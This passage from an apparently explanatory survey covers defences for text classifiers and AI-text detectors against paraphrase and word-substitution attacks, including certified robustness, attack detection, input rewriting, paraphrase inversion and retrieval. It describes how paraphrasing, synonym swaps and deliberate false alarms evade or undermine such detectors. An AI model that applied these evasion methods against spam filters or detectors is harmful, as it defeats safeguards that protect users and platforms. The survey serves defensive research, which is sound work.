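| Perrone and Romano, rewritten by the model that wrote it | 0.913 | 0.903 | 66.8% | 64.6% |
| *Attacking Only Half the Data*, one pass through DIPPER | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
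| Zha and colleagues, single sentences, three paraphrases | 0.793 | 0.797 | 6.3% | 6.2% |

RADAR's stability is less useful than it seems, because in two of these tests it caught few machine-generated texts even before paraphrasing. Binoculars had no adversarial training, and its detection rate fell more under DIPPER, but it still caught over three times as many of the paraphrased documents as RADAR.

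RADAR also makes serious errors on human writing. When *Attacking Only Half the Data* cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate appeared to rise from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. In a second collection, translating the machine texts into another language and back raised its AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956. When the human texts were translated this way too, the AUROC fell to 0.554 and RADAR flagged 37% of them. It had apparently learned to detect rewriting at least as much as machine authorship.

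RADAR does not reliably detect human text that a language model has paraphrased. Hu and colleagues reported in 2023 that it still worked when it was supposed to flag human news articles paraphrased by GPT-3.5. In Perrone and Romano's 2026 test, it did far worse on rewritten human texts, with an AUROC of 0.596. The tests used different models, instructions and texts, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that success with one rewriter may not extend to another.

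*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) notes that RADAR concentrates on paraphrase in a single language. The paper contrasts RADAR with GREATER, a 2025 detector trained against an attacker that looks for the most important words in a text and changes them. GREATER also updates its attacker and detector together, which takes more compute. It is designed to withstand a wider range of changes than paraphrase alone.

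### Certificates for listed synonyms

A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack using only a limited set of changes can alter the label.

Suppose an attacker can replace each word in the watches email only with a synonym from a fixed list. As before, the weights are invented and the filter blocks any message that scores above 1.7.

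| Original word | Weight | Listed synonyms | Lowest available weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.5 | affordable (0.3), inexpensive (0.9) | 0.3 |
| watches | 0.8 | timepieces (1.0) | 0.8 |
| free | 1.4 | complimentary (0.6) | 0.6 |
| shipping | 0.1 | delivery (0.1) | 0.1 |
| buy | 0.8 | order (0.4), purchase (0.6) | 0.4 |
| now | 0.2 | today (0.1) | 0.1 |
| **Score** | **4.8** | | **2.3** |

The list allows 144 versions of the email, counting the original. None can score below 2.3, so the filter will block every one. This guarantee, which does not require testing all the versions, is called a certificate.

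The spammer's actual message, "Affordable watches, delivery included, order today", still scores 1.5 and gets through. It replaces "free" with "included", which has a weight of −0.2 and is not on the list, so the certificate is still true but does not apply to this message. It also does not apply to "Order a watch today and pay little for it and nothing for delivery", which has more than twice as many words as the original and cannot be matched to it position by position.

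### Interval bounds and random votes

Neural networks do more than add up word weights, so they are harder to certify. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used interval bounds in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. For each number in a word's embedding, they take the lowest and highest values among the word and its listed synonyms. They then calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit could produce. If the correct label wins even in the worst case, no combination of listed synonyms can change the answer. They also trained the network to keep its worst-case loss low, using the min–max formula with a guaranteed upper limit on the loss in place of an attacker's best attempt.

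Interval bounds can be too loose because they include combinations of values that no real word would produce. Suppose a unit computes $2a-b$, and the only two permitted words have the values $(a,b)=(1,-1)$ and $(3,2)$. The real outputs are 3 and 4. But the intervals are 1 to 3 for $a$ and −1 to 2 for $b$, so the calculated output runs from 0 to 7. The excess can grow from layer to layer until the method fails to certify a text that is safe.

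Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the classifier as a black box. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies it by replacing words with synonyms to create many random versions of a text, classifying each version and taking a vote. If an attacker swaps a few words, many of the possible random versions stay the same, which limits how much the vote can change.

Suppose there are two labels, each word has ten possible random replacements, and a word and its synonym share eight of them. One swap can then shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points, so a label with more than 70% of the vote is safe. Two swaps can shift it by at most $1-0.8^2$, or 36 points, so the label needs more than 86%. Three swaps require more than 98.8%, and for four swaps no majority is large enough. The system estimates the vote from a sample, so its guarantee has a small, stated chance of error.

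More recent work extends smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius $d$, the number of words or word pieces that an attacker can change without altering the label:

$$f(w')=f(w)\quad\text{for every } w' \text{ with } \|w-w'\|_0\le d.$$

The term $\|w-w'\|_0$ counts the positions at which the two texts differ. Taken literally, this definition covers any replacement, not only synonyms, which is a problem if the radius is large. Swapping "moving" for "dull" in a film review alters one word but should change the label, so a certificate that the label stays the same guarantees a mistake. A full paraphrase, by contrast, should keep its label but may change nearly every word, which puts it far outside any sensible radius.

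### Certificates for freer rewording

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies decisions about whether two texts are similar, based on the distance between their embeddings. It comes a little closer to covering free paraphrase, because its list of harmless edits can include changing a sentence from active to passive as well as swapping synonyms. A separate list contains edits that change the meaning, such as adding "not" or altering a quantity.

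The method measures $R_{\text{inv}}$, the largest distance that any harmless edit moves the text's embedding, and $R_{\text{sig}}$, the smallest distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. A good system has a low $R_{\text{inv}}$ and a high $R_{\text{sig}}$. Both are necessary because a system that gave every text the same embedding would ignore every paraphrase but also miss every change of meaning.

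This certificate still covers only the edits listed in advance. Adding more edits makes the test stricter, because a new harmless edit can only raise $R_{\text{inv}}$ and a new meaning-changing edit can only lower $R_{\text{sig}}$. But no finite list contains every way of saying the same thing, and a language model can easily write a paraphrase that isn't on it.

Replacing the synonym list with a program that checks whether two texts mean the same would not solve the problem, because the guarantee would then depend on the program's accuracy, and an attacker could look for its errors too. Smoothing over random paraphrases instead of synonyms is also difficult, because the proof needs a limit on how much the random paraphrases of the attacker's text can differ from those of the original. Synonym lists allow this limit to be calculated by counting shared words, but with free paraphrase it would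 have to hold for every rewording an attacker might write.

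## Detecting or undoing a paraphrase before classification

A company that rents a classifier usually cannot retrain it, but it can check or alter each text before the classifier receives it. Four kinds of defence do this.

| Defence | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detection | The text, often with the classifier's reaction to it | A second model looks for traces of tampering | "Attacked" or "untouched" |
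| Input rewriting | The text | A language model replaces words that look like an attacker's | A cleaned text for the classifier |
| Paraphrase inversion | The text | One model checks whether the text is a machine paraphrase, and another guesses the original | A reconstructed original for the classifier |
| Retrieval | The text | The provider of a language model searches its stored outputs for a close match | "Our model wrote this" or "no match" |

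### Detecting an attack and naming it

Detectors need examples of attacked texts to learn from. *TCAB*, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), contains about 1.5 million, all of which misled a classifier. The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and a similar language model, XLNet. The texts came from six collections, three on sentiment in film reviews and tweets about climate change, and three on abuse in online comments.

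The benchmark has two main tasks. In attack detection, a program decides whether someone has altered a text. In attack labelling, it names the method or answers "none". Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to download a public tool instead of inventing their own, so knowing the tool could help a website trace an organised campaign.

The baseline program processes the text with BERT, counts surface features such as punctuation and unusual characters, and uses a language model to detect awkward phrasing. It also records the attacked classifier's response, including its confidence and gradients. On average, the program was right 91.7% of the time on detection, where guessing gives 50%, and 66.7% on labelling, where guessing among the 12 possible answers gives about 8%.

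These scores apply only to attacks that change characters or words, because the benchmark contains no full paraphrases. Some of its texts are easy to recognise as attacks, such as "the acting is aateurish". In the labelling task, the program must also choose from the listed attack methods, so it would mislabel any new one.

A detector can be right to flag a text as altered even when the classifier labels it correctly, because some attacks change the text's meaning. Mechanical Turk workers rated 5,581 of the attacked texts, and the original label still fitted 81% of the abusive comments but only about half of the sentiment texts. One attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in a sentence about acting. A detector should flag that sentence, but the classifier's new label, "positive", is correct.

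### Traces left by disguised authorship

Some attacks try harder to produce natural text, including software that disguises a writer's style. A journalist or activist who wants to stay anonymous may use it to evade authorship attribution, in which a classifier's labels are people's names. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) tested whether a program could detect that someone had used such software.

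One study examined three programs that disguise authorship. Two follow fixed rules, such as expanding contractions, substituting synonyms, and splitting or merging sentences. The third, Mutant-X, uses a genetic algorithm to search for the word changes that most confuse an attribution classifier.

The detectors use BERT or GPT-2 to estimate how probable each word is in its context. Many of the most successful versions sort these probabilities from high to low and plot them as a curve. An image-recognition network then extracts features from the curve's shape, and a small classifier uses them to label the text as original or disguised.

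Mahmood and colleagues report F1 scores, calculated from precision, $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, $R$, the share of disguised texts that the detector catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On disguised blog posts, the best detector had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.71, which gives an F1 score of 0.77. On short academic texts, it had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.85, for an F1 score of 0.92. Counting only disguised texts that had misled an attribution classifier, the F1 scores were 0.83 for blog posts and 0.95 for academic texts. The average of the four F1 scores is 0.87.

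This average somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because the researchers tried 160 versions and took the best for each test. The academic tests also contained only 47 and 30 disguised texts. Even so, the result shows that a program can often detect changes made to disguise a text. Replacement words tend to fit their context less well than the author's own, so the text becomes less "smooth", meaning it contains fewer highly probable words.

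Changes chosen by search were much harder to detect than changes made by rules. On the academic texts, the average detection error rate was 7% for one rule-based program, 48% for the other and 72% for Mutant-X. A modern language model would probably leave even less of this trace, since its paraphrases consist largely of probable words. A detector could look for unusually smooth text instead, but it would also flag honest emails tidied with AI.

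*Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes a related method for detectors of AI-written text. The method converts a text to a standard form, measures how much the text changed, and gives that measurement to the detector as extra evidence. The paper reports that this resists attacks better than adversarial training does. Misspellings and look-alike letters should stand out because they need a lot of correction, but a fluent paraphrase may need hardly any.

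### When attacks are rare

TCAB's detection scores come from tests with equal numbers of attacked and untouched texts. Attacks are much rarer on most websites, so a larger share of a detector's alarms there would be false.

Suppose that attackers have altered 1 text in 1,000, and that a detector catches 90% of the altered texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 texts:

| | Altered | Untouched | Total |
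|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| **Total** | **100** | **99,900** | **100,000** |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, or about 2%. If half of the texts were altered, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its F1 score would be 0.92 in the balanced test and 0.03 on the website.

For half of the alarms to be correct at this rate of attack, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of unaltered texts. Few studies of detectors measure error rates that low. The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. A website that deletes every flagged post would delete 55 unaltered posts for each altered one. If the system only runs flagged texts through a rewriting program that leaves ordinary text almost unchanged, most false alarms do little harm.

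### Alarms that undermine trust

Attackers can also cause unwanted alarms on purpose. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website where a classifier labels posts, a detector flags signs of tampering, and human moderators review the flagged posts. The attack alters a post so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. Moderators who repeatedly see a warning beside a correct label may stop trusting the detector, or the company running the site may abandon it.

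Rusert tested three detectors on news and film reviews. RedHerring lowered the detectors' average accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the collection, while the classifiers' accuracy generally stayed the same or rose. Three people then saw texts with the classifier's and detector's verdicts and judged whether each text had been attacked. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by an ordinary synonym attack and 87% of untouched texts.

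The detector is technically right to flag the RedHerring texts, since someone has altered them. Rusert counts these alarms as errors because the texts did not mislead the classifier. The human test measured disagreement with single verdicts, so it is only indirect evidence that moderators would lose trust over weeks of work.

The proposed remedy is to overrule the detector when the classifier is very confident, because RedHerring leaves the classifier's confidence high while ordinary attacks tend to lower it. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, one detector's average accuracy on news articles rose from 34.9% to 82.6% for RedHerring texts but fell from 96.8% to 88.9% for ordinary attacks. The remedy needs no retraining, but it would miss a paraphrase that made the classifier confident in the wrong label. Retraining a detector on RedHerring texts helped much less. Its accuracy on them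 rose by only 5 to 9 points and stayed below 17%.

### Rewriting the input

A website can clean every text before classification instead of relying on alarms. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a language model called ATINTER to do this. They attacked a classifier's training texts with TextFooler and saved every intermediate and final version. ATINTER learned to turn each version back into the original and to reproduce untouched texts unchanged.

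The table gives the percentage of correctly classified texts for which each attack failed, with BERT as the classifier. The attacks had no query limit.

| Attack | Film reviews, BERT alone | With ATINTER | News, BERT alone | With ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| PWWS, another synonym attack | 13.4% | 22.9% | 43.2% | 63.9% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% | 40.5% | 47.7% | 63.9% |
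| DeepWordBug | 18.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% | 49.7% |
| BAE | 33.9% | 34.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% |

The rewriter helped against attacks it had not seen in training, including DeepWordBug's misspellings, but on film reviews most attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary text fell slightly, from 92.4% to 92.0% on film reviews and from 94.9% to 94.7% on news.

Rewriting slows classification, which took 95 milliseconds per text with ATINTER and 22 with a defence that retrains part of the classifier. A larger rewriter works better. On film reviews, the five attacks failed an average of 29.4% of the time against ATINTER with 220 million parameters and 45.9% with 3 billion, compared with 20.4% against BERT alone.

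A separate rewriter can protect several classifiers. The version trained on film reviews with BERT raised RoBERTa's resistance to TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% without further training. It also raised a news classifier's resistance from 18.2% to 30.8%, but it helped little when the task was to judge the logical relation between two sentences, with a rise from 1.1% to only 2.8%.

Gupta and colleagues did not test ATINTER on full paraphrases, and it may not help much against them. It helped least against BAE, which they suggest is because BAE's replacements, chosen to fit the context, differ from the ones ATINTER learned to remove. A fluent paraphrase may have no odd words to remove at all. "Affordable watches, delivery included, order today" is ordinary English, so a rewriter that has learned to leave ordinary English unchanged is unlikely to restore "cheap" and "free".

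A defender could instead reword every incoming text at random, much as the NIST taxonomy suggests for prompts to generative models. This might defeat an attacker who had found one unusually damaging wording, because the rewording could remove it. It would help less if most natural rewordings misled the classifier, and it could change the meaning of legitimate messages.

### Recovering the original wording

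Paraphrase inversion tries to reconstruct the text that a paraphraser started from. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A classifier decides whether a language model has paraphrased the text. If not, the text goes straight to a detector of AI-written text.
2. If so, an inversion model writes 100 possible originals. It learned to do this from pairs of texts and their paraphrases.
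3. A program picks the candidate whose style differs most from the paraphrase, on the assumption that this is closest to the original style.
4. The detector judges the chosen candidate instead of the paraphrase.

In one example, paraphrasing changed a machine-written sentence about a technique that "achieves state-of-the-art results in segmenting brain tumors" into one about achieving "the best results in separating brain tumours". The inversion model restored the earlier phrase, and the detector again classified the sentence as machine-written.

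The full test mixed human texts, paraphrased human texts and paraphrased machine texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues wanted detectors to label only the paraphrased machine texts as machine-written, so a person's essay that AI had reworded still counted as human. These are AUROC scores before and after adding the pipeline:

| Detector | Reddit comments | Scientific texts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
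| Binoculars | 0.77 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.89 |
| RADAR | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 0.56 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.83 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 22% across seven detectors. Average AUROC rose by about 0.12, from 0.70 to 0.82, which is a large gain for a defence that leaves the detectors unchanged.

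The pipeline depends on its first step, a classifier that detects paraphrases, which had an F1 score of 0.94 on Reddit but only 0.67 on scientific texts. An alternative method, which ran the inversion model on every text and treated those it changed heavily as paraphrases, scored 0.52 on scientific texts. Binoculars then did worse with the pipeline (0.86) than without it (0.92).

Recovering human-written text is harder. The researchers measured recovery with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, where 100 means they are identical.

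| Original text | Paraphrase | One attempt at inversion | Best of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| Human-written | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| Human-written, paraphrased by GPT-4 | 21 | 26 | 41 |

An inversion model can often guess the probable words that another language model generated. People choose less predictable words, and a paraphrase often removes every trace of them. When Rivera Soto and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase "HELLO WORLD", it produced "Greetings, Universe!", which doesn't show that the original was in capitals.

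The scores for the best of 100 attempts also overstate what a defender could recover, because a defender cannot identify the best attempt without the original text. The GPT-4 row is encouraging because the inversion model was not trained on GPT-4's paraphrases, although these kept more of the original wording, which probably made them easier to invert.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested only detectors of AI-written text. A spam filter would often need to recover a message that a person wrote, which is harder. It might not need the exact wording if the reconstruction contained enough words typical of spam. But "Affordable watches, delivery included" could have come from "Cheap watches, free shipping" or from an honest shop's "Low-priced watches, postage included", and the paraphrase doesn't show which.

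### Searching a provider's records

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) propose that companies running language models store every output and let people check texts against the collection to find out whether the model wrote them. They tested the idea with DIPPER, a paraphraser they built.

In one version, a program computes an embedding $\mathbf{y}_i$ for each stored output and an embedding $\mathbf{y}'$ for a submitted text, and finds the closest match in meaning:

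$$\text{score}=\max_i\frac{\mathbf{y}'\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}.$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the text as generated by the company's model. An exact copy scores 1, the maximum. A paraphrase scores less, so a lower threshold catches more paraphrases but also flags more human texts that happen to resemble a stored output.

The researchers also tried BM25, a standard search method that gives more weight to rare words that two texts share. After DIPPER's heaviest paraphrasing of GPT-3.5's long answers, BM25 identified 96.2% of them, compared with 85.1% for the method that compares meanings and 38.1% for OpenAI's classifier. BM25 and the meaning-based method each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. BM25's success suggests that DIPPER kept many distinctive words, such as names and technical terms. A paraphraser that replaced more of them might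 be harder to catch.

Retrieval becomes harder as the collection grows. When the number of stored texts rose from 1 million to 15 million, the share of paraphrases detected fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for texts in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for texts in the style of Wikipedia. A popular service produces billions of outputs, so how well retrieval would work at full scale remains uncertain. Retrieval is also weaker on short texts. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens, but did much better with about 50 or more.

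Repeated paraphrasing also weakens retrieval. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced retrieval's accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that the reason is unclear. The search may have failed to recognise the same content in new words, or the paraphrasing may have changed the content so much that it no longer conveyed the attacker's original message.

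Storing the outputs would not be expensive. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Searching a month of outputs would take about 130 seconds on a laptop-class processor, and far less time on a company's own machines.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Outputs often repeat personal details from users' prompts, and someone could submit guesses to find out what the collection contains. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving access only to trusted people such as teachers, limiting the number of searches and returning only a yes or no. These limits would also make it harder for attackers to keep rewording a text until the search failed. But European data protection law lets people request the deletion of their data, and an attacker could use this right to remove the evidence. The researchers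 argue that detection justifies refusing such requests for a time, though a court might disagree.

The method also needs cooperation from many companies, because each can search only its own records. It cannot cover models that people download and run themselves, since nobody collects their outputs. It can also produce a false match when a model has reproduced a memorized human-written text, such as the Gettysburg Address, though a company could check for this by searching the model's training data too.

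European rules now encourage record-keeping without requiring it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to the labelling duties in the EU's AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), companies following the code are expected to watermark AI-generated text with hidden patterns that a program can detect. The code lists logging outputs, or storing condensed "fingerprints" of them, as optional.

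The code calls for marking and detection that withstand paraphrasing, and for logs that protect privacy, but Wilson Sonsini notes that it does not explain in detail how the logs should work. Texts under 200 tokens need no watermark, but a log could cover some of them, since retrieval worked reasonably well from about 50 tokens. Garina (2026) writes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that, according to the code, no single marking technique meets all the law's requirements, and forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in the content itself, is not yet reliable enough.
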